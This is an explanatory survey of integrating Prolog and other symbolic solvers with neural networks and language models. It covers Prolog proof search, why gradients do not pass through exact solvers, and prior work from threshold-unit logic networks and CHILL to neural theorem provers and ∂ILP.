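# Embedding symbolic solvers such as Prolog engines into neural language models: prior work and open problems

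## What a Prolog engine does, and why gradients do not pass through it

A symbolic solver is a program that computes exact answers from formally stated facts, rules or constraints. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. The solver can carry out a deduction of thousands of steps without error if someone first writes the problem in its notation. The language model handles ordinary English, but it can make mistakes in a long exact computation. Researchers have tried to combine the two, an approach called neuro-symbolic AI, since the 1980s, when they built logical formulas out of artificial neurons. By 2026, some were writing whole interpreters into a model's weights.

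Much of the prior work uses Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and an engine searches for proofs of a query. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) traces the language to Marseille in 1972. Alain Colmerauer was working on the analysis of French and wanted a system through which people and machines could communicate. He and Robert Kowalski found that a proof procedure could run suitably written logical statements as a program. The first large use of Prolog was therefore processing human language, a task now done by language models.

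### Facts, rules and the search for a proof

Here is a complete Prolog program, with two facts and one rule:

```
parent(ann, bob).
parent(bob, cal).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

Lower-case names are constants, which stand for particular things, and capital letters are variables. The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma between two conditions means "and", so the rule makes X a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. No line of the program states who anyone's grandparent is, so a user enters the query `grandparent(ann, W)` to request a value of W that makes the statement provable.

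The engine keeps a list of goals it still has to prove. It takes the leftmost goal and searches the program from top to bottom for a fact, or the head of a rule (the part before `:-`), that unifies with the goal. Unification means making two logical expressions identical by finding values for their variables. A constant unifies with itself and with no other constant. A variable can take any value, and then has that value wherever it occurs.

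1. The goal list holds `grandparent(ann, W)`. Neither fact has the right name. The head of the rule, `grandparent(X, Z)`, unifies with the goal if X is `ann` and Z is the same variable as W. The engine puts the conditions of the rule in place of the goal: `parent(ann, Y), parent(Y, W)`.
2. The leftmost goal is now `parent(ann, Y)`. It unifies with `parent(ann, bob)`, which gives Y the value `bob` and turns the remaining goal into `parent(bob, W)`. Another `parent` fact remains untried for this goal, so the engine records a choice point.
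3. The goal `parent(bob, W)` does not unify with `parent(ann, bob)`, because `bob` and `ann` are different constants. It does unify with `parent(bob, cal)`, and W becomes `cal`.
4. The goal list is empty. The engine has a proof and prints `W = cal`.

If the user asks for another answer, the engine goes back to the choice point, erases the values it has given to Y and W since then, and tests `parent(ann, Y)` against the remaining fact, `parent(bob, cal)`. That fails, no clause remains, and the engine reports that it has no more answers. (Most real systems index facts by their first argument and would skip the hopeless fact at once.)

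Returning to the last choice after a failure is called backtracking, and it takes more steps when an early choice is wrong. If `parent(ann, dee)` is at the top of the program, the engine first sets Y to `dee` and finds nothing that unifies with `parent(dee, W)`. It then goes back, erases `dee`, sets Y to `bob` and reaches `cal` as before. Blackburn, Bos and Striegnitz (2003), in *Proof Search*, draw such a run as a tree, with a list of goals at each node and a branch for each choice. A leaf with an empty list is a proof. Prolog explores the tree depth-first, following one branch to its end before it looks at the next.

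Values in Prolog can also have parts, which can themselves have parts. Körner and colleagues' test for whether a system deserves the name Prolog is that it must accept this two-line definition of joining lists and answer queries about it in every direction.

```
append([], X, X).
append([H | X], Y, [H | Z]) :- append(X, Y, Z).
```

The notation `[H | X]` describes a list with first element H and remainder X. The query `append([1, 2], [c, d], R)` joins two lists, while `append(A, B, [1, 2])` runs the same two-line definition backwards and finds, through backtracking, all three ways to split `[1, 2]` in two. The definition sets no limit on the length of a list.

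### The limits of Prolog, and the other solvers

Prolog covers only part of first-order logic, the general language of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". Its clauses are Horn clauses, which have a single conclusion that follows from any number of conditions joined by "and". A Horn clause cannot state that everyone in the village is either a farmer or a miller, because that conclusion contains an "or". It also cannot state that Cal has no children. Prolog systems partly make up for this with negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails. This is reasonable when the program lists everything that is true. If the list is incomplete, the engine treats an omitted fact as false without warning, which matters a good deal when a language model writes the program.

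SLD-resolution, the proof method underlying Prolog, is complete for Horn clauses, which means that whenever a query follows from the program, a proof exists somewhere in the search tree. *A Survey of the Proof-Theoretic Foundations of Logic Programming* (2021) credits this result to Krzysztof Apt and Maarten van Emden, who proved it in 1982. Prolog's standard strategy, depth-first search, may never find a proof that exists, and *Reversible Debugging in Logic Programming* (2020) describes it as sound but incomplete in general. A chapter of the SWI-Prolog manual, *tabling.doc*, gives a simple example, a program whose first rule is that X has a railway connection to Y if X has one to some Z and Z has one to Y. To prove a connection from Amsterdam, the engine must first prove another connection from Amsterdam, which requires the same rule again, so it loops forever and never reaches the facts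 about actual railway lines further down.

The remedy in that chapter is tabling. The engine stores each goal together with its answers, suspends a goal that recurs inside its own proof, and resumes it with answers from the table. With one added line, the railway program lists the four reachable cities and stops. Tabling also avoids repeated work. A direct Prolog definition of the Fibonacci numbers took 0.4 seconds to compute the 30th, and the time grows exponentially. The tabled version took a millisecond. A tabled program is guaranteed to end only if it has no side effects and its terms stay within a bounded size.

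Other solvers make different bargains between what one can state and what the machine can promise.

- Datalog is Prolog without compound terms such as lists, so a program has only finitely many possible conclusions and a solver can derive them all and stop.
- Constraint logic programming keeps Prolog's rules and search but replaces unification with a more general procedure that can solve, for example, equations over real numbers or over whole numbers in a range.
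- A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or establishes that none exist.
- An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic, arrays or other structures with known laws.
- An answer-set solver takes rules that describe a search problem, substitutes constants for all the variables, and computes the stable models, the sets of facts that the rules jointly support; unlike a Prolog query, this computation always ends.

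*Reliable Reasoning Beyond Natural Language* (Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi, 2024) includes a puzzle that illustrates the benefit of constraints. The task is to find a four-digit number that ends in an odd digit and whose digits strictly decrease from left to right and add up to 20. One digit must be four times another, and the middle two must differ by more than 3. A constraint program can state these conditions almost word for word, in any order, and the solver returns 9821. GPT-4, reasoning in prose, answered 9731, in which no digit is four times another.

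### How a network learns, and where the signal stops

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Each layer of the network takes these vectors and computes a new one for each token, called the token's hidden state, which it passes to the next layer. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The weights are the numbers that govern these computations, and training adjusts them.

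Adjusting the weights requires a loss, a single number that measures the error. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If that probability was 0.490, the loss is 0.7133; raising it to 0.491 lowers the loss to 0.7113. The gradient lists the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and training moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Since a weight in an early layer affects the loss only through the later layers, the computer uses the chain rule of calculus to find its rate, multiplying together the rates of all the steps in between. If any one of those steps has a rate of zero, the whole product is zero.

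In the next example, one of the steps is a Prolog engine. A network reads a blurred family record to find the name of Ann's child. It gives `bob` a score of 0.51 and `rob` 0.49. The software picks the name with the higher score, writes the fact `parent(ann, bob)` and passes it to the engine, whose program also contains `parent(bob, cal)` and `parent(rob, eve)`. The engine returns Cal as Ann's grandchild. The correct answer is Eve, so the loss is 1 instead of 0.

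Training should raise the score of `rob`. But if the scores move to 0.509 for `bob` and 0.491 for `rob`, the software still picks `bob`, the engine still answers `cal`, and the loss is still 1. If *s* is the score of `rob` and 1 − *s* the score of `bob`, the loss is 1 for every *s* below 0.5 and 0 for every *s* above it, so the derivative is zero in both ranges. At *s* = 0.5, the answer jumps from Cal to Eve and the derivative does not exist. A network that was nearly right therefore gets no training signal, just like one that gave `rob` a score of 0.01.

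In *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019) give the general form of the argument. Their solvers take a vector of numbers *w*, such as road lengths, and return the *y* from a finite set, such as all possible routes, that minimises a cost *c*(*w*, *y*). Because the set is finite, *y* is a piecewise constant function of *w*. Lengthening one road by a centimetre almost always leaves the best route unchanged, but occasionally changes it drastically. The gradient therefore exists almost everywhere but is zero there, which makes it useless for learning, and they conclude that a lack of differentiability is a poor description of the problem.

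Prolog is a slightly harder case than theirs, because a route planner takes numbers as input, whereas a Prolog engine takes symbols such as `bob` or `rob`, which cannot be changed by a small amount. The flat function appears only when we treat the choice of symbol and the proof search as one function. The difficulty also depends on the training data. If the blurred name itself is labelled `rob`, the network can learn from that label with the ordinary loss, without the engine. The problem arises when the data contain only the final answer, Eve, and the network has to learn from it which name it should have read.

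Trying every reading in turn takes two runs of the engine for one uncertain name with two candidates, but 1,048,576 runs for twenty such names. Vlastelica and colleagues reject the related method of estimating a gradient by nudging each input separately, because it calls the solver too often when there are many inputs. The alternative is a relaxation, which replaces the exact operation with a smooth one. However, an algorithm with a useful derivative has to output continuous values, so it solves a somewhat different problem from the one posed. Most methods devised since either accept this change to the problem, construct a substitute gradient around an exact solver, or do without a gradient through the solver and reward whole attempts by their results.

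### Fixed vectors and open-ended search

Even with a perfect gradient, a Prolog engine and a neural model would be hard to combine. A Prolog term can nest to any depth and a goal list can grow to any length, while a hidden state has the same number of entries whether it represents one name or a family tree. A model can spread a large structure over the hidden states of many tokens, but it must then find every occurrence of a variable such as Y and give each the same value. A Prolog engine does this exactly and at once.

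Running time is a similar problem, because the number of steps varies between Prolog queries but a network's depth is fixed. The SWI-Prolog manual shows a tabled Fibonacci program computing the 1,000th number in 52,991 inferences, with each addition depending on the result of the one before. Another query might take three inferences, or never end. A network with a hundred layers applies all of them to each token, however hard the question is. Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi write that a single pass through the network cannot implement a conditional loop, and that the architecture also makes backtracking, exhaustive search and the accurate storage of any number of rules difficult.

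Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi's argument holds for a single pass. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering, known as a chain of thought, gets another pass with every token and can use its own text as memory. Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi worked with GPT-4 and older models, and doubted that word-by-word prediction leaves much room for recovery from errors. Reinforcement learning has since produced models that go back over their own reasoning, as Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) note of DeepSeek-R1 in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*. The fixed amount of computation per token is therefore a real limit, but a model can get around it by writing more. This makes the output longer, and each written step is another chance of a mistake. Failed branches also stay in the text alongside those still being explored, whereas Prolog would erase them.

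### Where a solver can sit

How much these obstacles matter depends on the place of the solver in the system. There are four main possibilities.

| Place of the solver | When the exact engine runs | Does a gradient have to cross it? | What is exact when the model is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the model, as a tool | In use | No | Each deduction from the program that the model wrote |
| In the training loss or reward | In training | For a loss, yes, so a smooth version of the rules usually takes the engine's place; for a reward, no | Nothing |
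| Inside the network, as a layer | In training and in use | Yes, if the layers before it are to learn from the final answer | The computation of that layer |
| In the weights | Never, or only beforehand, to produce training examples | No | For compiled weights, the steps of the program, up to a set size; for learned weights, nothing |

Language models most often use a solver as a tool. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which the model translates the problem into a formal language, the solver derives an answer, and the model puts the answer back into words. The solver is typically a fixed engine that nobody trains, as *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, so the zero gradient does no harm. The weak point is the translation, because a program can run perfectly and still misstate the original problem, and the engine cannot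 detect the error. In an experiment in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025), GPT-4 translated logic puzzles into input for the SAT solver MiniSAT, and accuracy reached about 100 per cent at every level of difficulty. The puzzles followed fixed templates, so the model had very little to interpret and little chance of mistranslating them.

With a loss, the designer adds a penalty that grows as the network's outputs break a logical rule. The network learns to respect the rule on the training data, but nothing enforces it after training. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, contrast this with building the knowledge into the network's structure, where it also contributes to every later answer. A reward is less demanding than a loss because it need not be differentiable. Mellgren and colleagues run the Prolog program that a model has written,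 compare the result with the known answer, and score the attempt. In some of their tests, the model can also call the same engine while it works on a problem.

A solver used as a layer sits between parts of the network that learn. Vlastelica and colleagues had a network estimate from a picture of a map how hard each square is to cross, then passed the estimates to an unmodified shortest-path program. The gradient problem applies in full in this arrangement, so they had to build a substitute for the missing derivative.

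A language model's weights can take over the solver's work in two ways. In the first, Yang and colleagues describe systems in which a solver writes out its reasoning on many problems and a language model trains on these records until it can produce similar ones. The model imitates the solver and may do so incorrectly. In the second, a compiler translates a program into weights without any learning from data, so the network carries out the program's steps by construction.

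The phrase "embedding a solver in a language model" is therefore ambiguous. Some people use it for any close coupling, including tool use, although *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes tool use as the reverse, with the language model as one module of a larger symbolic reasoning system. In machine learning, an "embedding" is also the vector that represents a word or symbol. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, use the word in a similar sense for methods that turn facts into arrays of numbers, which need not involve a solver. In the strict sense, a model embeds a solver when the solver's operations are part of the computation that leads from the model's input to its output, either as a layer or in the weights. Scaraggi and colleagues find no agreed classification of neuro-symbolic systems. The best-known one, by the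 computer scientist Henry Kautz, has six types and reserves the last for full integration of the neural and symbolic parts, which Kautz judged no existing system had achieved.

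## Logic built from artificial neurons, and questions translated into Prolog, 1986 to 2008

The designers of the first networks to carry out logical deduction worked out the weights in advance instead of having the networks learn them, so that running a network amounted to applying rules. They built on a 1943 result by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. Bader and Hitzler's *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration* begins its history of the field with this result. McCulloch and Pitts described a simplified neuron, the threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A unit with two inputs, each with a weight of 1, computes "and" if its threshold is 1.5 and "or" if its threshold is 0.5. A unit with one input, a weight of −1 and a threshold of −0.5 computes "not".

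Research on networks of artificial neurons, then called connectionist systems, increased in the 1980s, when backpropagation, which uses the chain rule to compute gradients, made training practical. In the 1990s, other researchers used an unmodified Prolog engine and trained a program to translate English questions into Prolog.

### Inference as a fall in energy

In a symmetric network, the connection between two units has the same weight in both directions, and a formula assigns a number, called the energy, to every pattern of on and off units. Each unit switches whenever that lowers the energy, until no single switch can lower it further. In 1986, Dana Ballard applied this idea to logical inference for relations with a single argument, according to *The Core Method* by Bader, Hitzler and colleagues. In 1991, Gadi Pinkas connected it to satisfiability, the problem SAT solvers address. He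 showed that finding values that make a propositional formula true is equivalent to finding the lowest possible energy of a network, as Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler summarise in *The Integration of Connectionism and First-Order Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*.

For example, the condition "A or B" becomes the penalty (1 − A)(1 − B), which is 1 if both units are off and 0 otherwise. "If A then B" becomes A(1 − B). The energy is the sum of the penalties, so it equals the number of broken conditions and is zero exactly when the formula is true.

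The network may stop before it reaches the lowest energy. Suppose that six "if" conditions require A, B and C to be all true or all false, and a seventh requires A or B. Turning on all three units satisfies every condition. With all three off, only the seventh condition fails, but turning on any single unit breaks at least two. A network that starts with every unit off therefore stays there, with an energy of 1 and the wrong answer. A SAT solver would backtrack and find the solution. The network also gets stuck above zero when a formula has no solution, so getting stuck doesn't show whether a solution exists.

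### A network for one round of consequences

Steffen Hölldobler and Yvonne Kalinke took a more direct route in 1994. Their network computes the immediate consequence operator of a program, written T_P. This function takes a set of statements assumed to be true and returns the head of every rule whose conditions all hold in that set. According to *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025), early work on putting logic programs into networks concentrated on building or learning this function. The method requires a propositional program, one whose statements contain no variables, such as this one:

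```
smoke.
alarm :- smoke.
brigade :- alarm, smoke, \+ drill.
```

The sign `\+` means "not" in Prolog. In the program, there is smoke, smoke sets off the alarm, and someone calls the fire brigade if there is an alarm and smoke but no drill.

Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda give the full construction in *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks*. The input and output layers each have one unit per statement, here `smoke`, `alarm`, `drill` and `brigade`, and all these units have a threshold of 0.5. A hidden layer between them has one unit per rule. Each condition of a rule connects to the rule's hidden unit with a weight of 1, or −1 if the condition is negated. The hidden unit's threshold is the number of non-negated conditions minus 0.5, and it connects to the output unit for the rule's head with a weight of 1.

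| Rule | Weights from the input layer | Threshold | Output unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `smoke.` | none | −0.5 | `smoke` |
| `alarm :- smoke.` | `smoke` 1 | 0.5 | `alarm` |
| `brigade :- alarm, smoke, \+ drill.` | `alarm` 1, `smoke` 1, `drill` −1 | 1.5 | `brigade` |

The outputs feed back to the matching inputs, and the network runs until nothing changes. Suppose that every input is off at the start.

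1. The first hidden unit receives 0, which is above its threshold of −0.5, so `smoke` comes on. The other two hidden units stay off.
2. With `smoke` on, the second hidden unit receives 1 and turns on `alarm`. The third also receives 1, which is short of 1.5.
3. With `smoke` and `alarm` on, the third hidden unit receives 2 and turns on `brigade`.
4. The same three outputs come on again, so the network has settled.

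If `drill` is on at the start, it goes off after one round, because no rule supports it. The network treats a statement it cannot derive as false, as Prolog does under negation as failure. To announce a drill, the programmer must add the fact `drill.`, which needs one more hidden unit. The third hidden unit then receives at most 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and `brigade` stays off.

The hidden layer is necessary. Hitzler and colleagues use a program in which A follows from B alone, from C and D together, or from E and F together. If the inputs connected directly to A, the weights of C and D would have to add up to at least the threshold, and so would those of E and F, so the four weights would total at least twice the threshold. But C and E together must not turn on A, nor must D and F, so the same four weights would also have to total less than twice the threshold.

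Each round takes two steps, however many rules the program has, because all the hidden units work at once. The number of rounds depends on the longest chain of deductions, so the feedback loop lets the network run longer on harder problems. For a program of *n* rules without "not", Hitzler and colleagues put the worst case at 3*n* steps.

Hitzler and colleagues prove that the network settles on the same answer from any starting pattern if the program is acyclic, meaning that one can number its statements so that every head has a higher number than its conditions. The rule `a :- \+ a.` is cyclic, and its network switches `a` on and off forever. The rule `a :- a.` is also cyclic, and its network leaves `a` in its starting state. Standard Prolog would loop on this second rule, as on the railway program, while a network that starts with everything off correctly derives nothing.

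### Rules as a starting point for training

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik's KBANN system converts an expert's rules, which may be only roughly right, into a neural network and then corrects them by training on examples. Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik tested it on splice junctions, the places in DNA where a cell cuts out a superfluous stretch when it makes a protein. They started with rules that recognised the junctions approximately, converted them into network weights, and adjusted the weights through training. Bader, Hitzler and colleagues credit Towell and Shavlik with showing in 1994 that such networks performed better than both hand-built classifiers and networks trained on examples alone.

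Hölldobler and Kalinke's network cannot learn in this way, because a threshold unit has the same zero gradient as a Prolog engine. *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system* (Garcez and Zaverucha, 1999) relaxes that network by replacing its hidden threshold units with sigmoidal ones, whose output rises along a smooth S-shaped curve. It also removes KBANN's limits on how many conditions a rule can have and how many rules can share a head.

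The input to the third hidden unit in the fire-alarm network is 0.5 above the unit's threshold when the rule applies and 0.5 below it when one condition is missing. The standard logistic curve turns these values into outputs of 0.62 and 0.38, which hardly separate true from false. Multiplying the weights and threshold by 10 changes the outputs to 0.993 and 0.007. The slope at those points is then about 0.07, which is small but enough for training.

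*Experiments on Theory Refinement*, a chapter in a book on the resulting system, C-IL2P, covers two DNA problems. It reports that C-IL2P was at least as accurate as KBANN and ordinary backpropagation on new examples, and much more accurate than either on the training examples.

Training may also cause a hidden unit that began as an exact copy of a rule to compute something else, and Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler warn that the initial knowledge may be lost. Garcez and others wrote algorithms to extract a revised set of rules from the trained network so that a person could check them.

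### McCarthy's objection

All these networks have a unit for each complete statement. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected to this in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, a commentary published in 1988. In the draft (McCarthy, 1987), he wrote that the connectionist examples suffered from a "unary or even propositional fixation". One well-known network classified rooms by contents such as a stove. McCarthy asked how it could learn that a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room. Its inputs described one room at a time, so he thought one might have to build an entirely different network and reuse nothing.

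He raised a related problem with NETtalk, a network that used 20,000 weights to pronounce written English. Someone who hears that Q stands for a "ch" sound in Chinese names can apply this at once, presumably without adjusting thousands of connections in the brain. A Prolog program would need one new clause to add the rule.

Writing out every case of a rule removes its variables, but the network grows quickly. The grandparent rule has three variables, so for three people it has 27 cases and needs a hidden unit for each. For 1,000 people it needs a billion. If the program contains lists, there are infinitely many cases. A network could instead perform unification, but Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler note that in one such design the number of units grows with the square of the size of the terms and the number of connections with the cube. A proof may also use the same rule several times with different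 values, and nobody can tell in advance how many copies of the rule the proof will need.

Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde's Shruti system (1993) represents a variable's value through timing, which avoids writing out the cases. Each constant and each argument of a relation has a unit, and units that fire at the same moment in a repeating cycle are bound together. In an example from Bader and Hitzler, anyone who receives a gift owns it, and anyone who owns a thing can sell it. To find out whether Josephine can sell the book, the user makes Josephine's unit fire together with the "seller" unit, and the book's unit fire together with the "thing sold" unit at a different moment in the cycle. The connections carry both rhythms back to "owns" and then to "gives", where they match the stored fact that John gave Josephine the book.

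The same connections work for any seller and any object. However, Shruti has no compound terms such as lists, and it can use each relation only a fixed number of times in one piece of reasoning. The grandparent rule already needs "parent" twice. Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler point out that even a Datalog program may require exponentially many copies of a rule, so no fixed limit is enough for every program.

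*Fewer Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (Garcez, 2005) replied directly to McCarthy. It relies on modal logic, which adds "necessarily" and "possibly" to propositional logic and interprets them through a set of possible worlds and the links between them. Garcez and his colleagues built one network for each world and connected the networks along the links. He argued that networks had gone beyond propositions, because modal logic translates into first-order logic with two variables. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017) presents modal logic as a possible compromise between what a network can express and how efficiently it can learn.

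This method handles the pantry example. With each room as a world and each door as a link, a room is a butler's pantry if one door leads to the kitchen and another to the dining room. But the designer needs a network for every room and must rewire the networks for each house. The grandparent rule falls outside the two-variable fragment because it relates three people at once. Garcez acknowledged that the method cannot handle infinite domains, because it would need infinitely many copies of the network.

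Another reply encodes infinitely many truth values as a single number. For example, the statements of a program that defines even and odd numbers can be listed in a fixed order: 0 is even, 0 is odd, 1 is even, 1 is odd, and so on. Writing 1 for each true statement and 0 for each false one gives the digits of a fraction in base 4, which begins 0.10011001 when the truth values are correct. The operator T_P then becomes a function from numbers to numbers. For suitable acyclic programs this function is continuous, so by a theorem of Ken-ichi Funahashi, a three-layer network can approximate it as closely as desired.

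The guarantee covers only the statements up to some point in the list, and a closer approximation may need a larger network. An ordinary 64-bit floating-point number can hold only about 26 statements in this code, so later versions spread the digits over several numbers. The theorem also does not include a method for finding the network. Researchers had a practical construction by 2005, and Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler (2007) reported experiments showing that it was feasible.

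A third possibility was to train a network to compress a nested term into a fixed-length vector and then unpack it. Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler cited tests in which such networks could not reliably store and recall terms nested more than five levels deep. They also called every application of connectionist inference they had seen a toy example. Their criticism still partly applies. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) observe that neuro-symbolic systems have commonly used propositional logic or relations over a finite set of things.

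### Learning to translate questions

A Prolog engine already handles variables, lists and search. John Zelle and Raymond Mooney kept the engine and automated the step before it, the translation of an English question into a query. They called their system CHILL. Zelle and Mooney (1996), in *Learning to Parse Database Queries Using Inductive Logic Programming*, applied it to a database of US geography, which contains about 800 Prolog facts according to the University of Texas' *Welcome to Geoquery!* page. One of the questions asks for the capital of the state with the largest population. Its translation is:

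```
answer(C, (capital(S,C), largest(P, (state(S), population(S,P)))))
```

The engine looks for a state S whose population P is the largest, and returns its capital C.

CHILL learns a parser in Prolog that reads a sentence from left to right and keeps the pieces it has built on a stack. At each step, the parser either adds the next word to the stack or combines pieces already there. *Comparative Results on Using Inductive Logic Programming for Corpus-based Parser Construction* (Zelle and Mooney, 1996) explains how CHILL learns which to do. CHILL first collects every operation that the training examples require. These operations start with no conditions on their use, so the parser can combine almost any pieces. CHILL then searches for a correct analysis of each training sentence and records where each operation was right and where it would have been wrong.

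CHILL uses inductive logic programming to learn conditions from these records in the form of Prolog rules. For example, one operation makes a noun the doer of an action. In "the man ate the pasta", it should apply to "man" and "ate" but not to "pasta" and "ate". CHILL can learn a rule that allows the operation only for a group of nouns such as "man", "boy" and "girl". The system forms this group itself, and Zelle and Mooney label it "animate" for readers. No step uses a gradient, so the Prolog engine doesn't interfere with training.

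People unfamiliar with the system made up questions for the experiments, and an analyst wrote a query for each. The original set had 250 questions, and later versions grew to 880. Zelle and Mooney counted a translation as correct if it produced exactly the same answer as the analyst's query. This measures what a user would care about, although a wrong query can sometimes return the right answer by luck.

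With 175 or more training questions, CHILL was more accurate than Geobase, a hand-written English interface that came with a commercial Prolog system. In the best of ten trials, it learned a 1,100-line parser that answered 84 per cent of new questions correctly, but the average over all ten stayed below 70 per cent. The remaining errors came from translating the questions into Prolog.

Much of CHILL's success depended on the parsing framework that Zelle and Mooney supplied. In a separate test of analysing the grammar of sentences about air travel, CHILL scored 84 per cent on a measure that gives credit for partly correct analyses. The same learning method scored 20 per cent when it had to learn a whole parser from scratch. CHILL also needed someone who knew Prolog to write a query for every training question, a requirement that language models later relaxed.

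## Provers made differentiable by letting symbols match approximately, 2016 to 2026

A Prolog engine with a rule for `grandfatherOf` cannot answer a question about `grandpaOf`, because the two names do not unify. Zelle and Mooney dealt with this by training CHILL to produce the exact names in its database. Later researchers instead changed the engine to use soft unification, in which two different symbols match to a degree set by the similarity of their vectors. Soft unification also helps with the missing gradient, because the degree of match varies smoothly with the vectors.

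### Proofs with scores

*End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2017) introduced the neural theorem prover. Like Prolog, it uses backward chaining, searching from a goal through rules to facts, and binds variables to symbols. But it represents each predicate and constant as a vector, and it scores the match between two of these symbols as exp(−*d*), where *d* is the distance between their vectors. The score is 1 for identical symbols and approaches 0 as the vectors move apart. The prover gives each proof the score of its weakest match and each query the score of its best proof.

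Here is a small program for such a prover:

```
fatherOf(abe, homer).
parentOf(homer, bart).
grandfatherOf(X, Y) :- fatherOf(X, Z), parentOf(Z, Y).
```

The query is `grandpaOf(abe, bart)`. Suppose that `grandpaOf` matches `grandfatherOf` at 0.9 and that no other two different symbols match at more than 0.5.

1. The prover compares the query with the head of the rule. The predicates match at 0.9, X becomes `abe` and Y becomes `bart`.
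2. The first condition is now `fatherOf(abe, Z)`. It matches the first fact exactly, and Z becomes `homer`. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1, so it stays at 0.9.
3. The second condition, `parentOf(homer, bart)`, matches the second fact exactly. The proof is complete, with a score of 0.9.

Prolog would have failed at the first step. The neural prover also has to follow the poor matches. It compares the query directly, and each condition of the rule, with every fact, which produces five more proofs. All five contain a match of 0.5 or less, so the query scores 0.9.

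If the query is true, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. This equals the distance *d* between the vectors of `grandpaOf` and `grandfatherOf`, because their similarity is exp(−*d*). Training therefore pulls only these two vectors together. The other symbols in the best proof get no gradient because the minimum depends only on the weakest match, and the other five proofs get none because the maximum depends only on the best proof. If the first fact were `dadOf(abe, homer)`, and `dadOf` matched `fatherOf` at 0.8, the proof would score 0.8 and the whole gradient would go to `dadOf` and `fatherOf`.

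DeepProbLog and the engine in Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov's *XLOG* (2026) compute probabilities, but a score of 0.9 from the neural prover does not mean that the statement is 90 per cent likely. Unlike Prolog, the neural prover also has no compound terms such as lists, stops at a fixed depth, and cannot use the same rule twice within a proof.

Rocktäschel and Riedel trained the prover on known facts and on false ones made by swapping constants. They hid each known fact while the prover tried to prove it, since the fact would otherwise match itself perfectly and produce no gradient. The prover can also learn rules from user-supplied templates such as `#1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #3(Z, Y)`, in which each numbered placeholder has its own vector. After training, replacing each placeholder with the known predicate whose vector is nearest gives a readable rule. From a database of countries, the prover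 learned that if X is located in Z and Z in Y, then X is located in Y.

Rocktäschel and Riedel compared the prover with ComplEx, a model that scores each fact from its vectors and uses no rules. Their main measure was the mean reciprocal rank, an average that counts 1 when the right answer is ranked first, a half when it is second, and so on. On a database of kinship terms, the prover scored 0.60 and ComplEx 0.81. When the prover shared its vectors with ComplEx and the two trained together, it scored 0.80 on kinship, and 0.93 on medical concepts against 0.89 for ComplEx alone. Rocktäschel and Riedel took this as evidence that unification by itself gives too weak a signal for learning good vectors.

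### Weights on candidate rules

Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, kept the symbols exact but let candidate rules count to different degrees. Their system, ∂ILP, generates every rule that fits a template and gives each one a weight, then converts the weights into shares that add up to 1. Starting from the facts, it applies all the candidates at once in each of a fixed number of rounds. Hölldobler and Kalinke's network also worked in rounds, but in ∂ILP a statement can have any truth value between 0 and 1.

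Suppose ∂ILP is learning `grandparent` from two candidate rules, the correct one with a share of 0.7 and one that reverses the generations with a share of 0.3. A network reading old records has given `parent(ann, bob)` a value of 0.9 and `parent(bob, cal)` a value of 0.8. The correct rule multiplies these to give `grandparent(ann, cal)` a value of 0.72, while the reversed rule gives it 0. The weighted average after one round is 0.7 × 0.72, or 0.504. If the training data mark the statement as true, increasing the correct rule's share would reduce the loss, so gradient descent raises its weight.

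The gradient also reaches both `parent` values, because the rule multiplies them. If the rule took their minimum, as the neural theorem prover does, only the smaller value would receive a gradient. Evans and Grefenstette tested both versions from 200 random starting points per task. On the grandparent task, the product version succeeded from 96.5 per cent of the starting points and the minimum version from 61 per cent. The minimum version did better on only one of the 20 tasks.

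∂ILP solved all 20 tasks from at least some starting points. In one task, it was trained only on the numbers from 0 to 6 and had to learn which are divisible by three. It invented the relations "two more than" and "three more than" and used them in a recursive rule that works for numbers of any size. An ordinary network had failed at a similar task, and Evans and Grefenstette attributed this to what McCarthy had called the propositional fixation. ∂ILP found the rule from only 10 per cent of its starting points. Evans and Grefenstette recommend running it perhaps 100 times and keeping the run with the lowest training loss.

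A conventional rule learner must fit every example, so a single wrong label can stop it from finding the right rule. ∂ILP only has to keep the total error small. Evans and Grefenstette deliberately mislabelled some of the training data in six tasks. With 5 per cent of the labels wrong, the mean squared error on new data was 0.000 in all six. With 10 per cent wrong, it was 0.000 in four tasks and 0.005 and 0.065 in the other two. With 20 per cent wrong, it ranged from 0.005 to 0.171.

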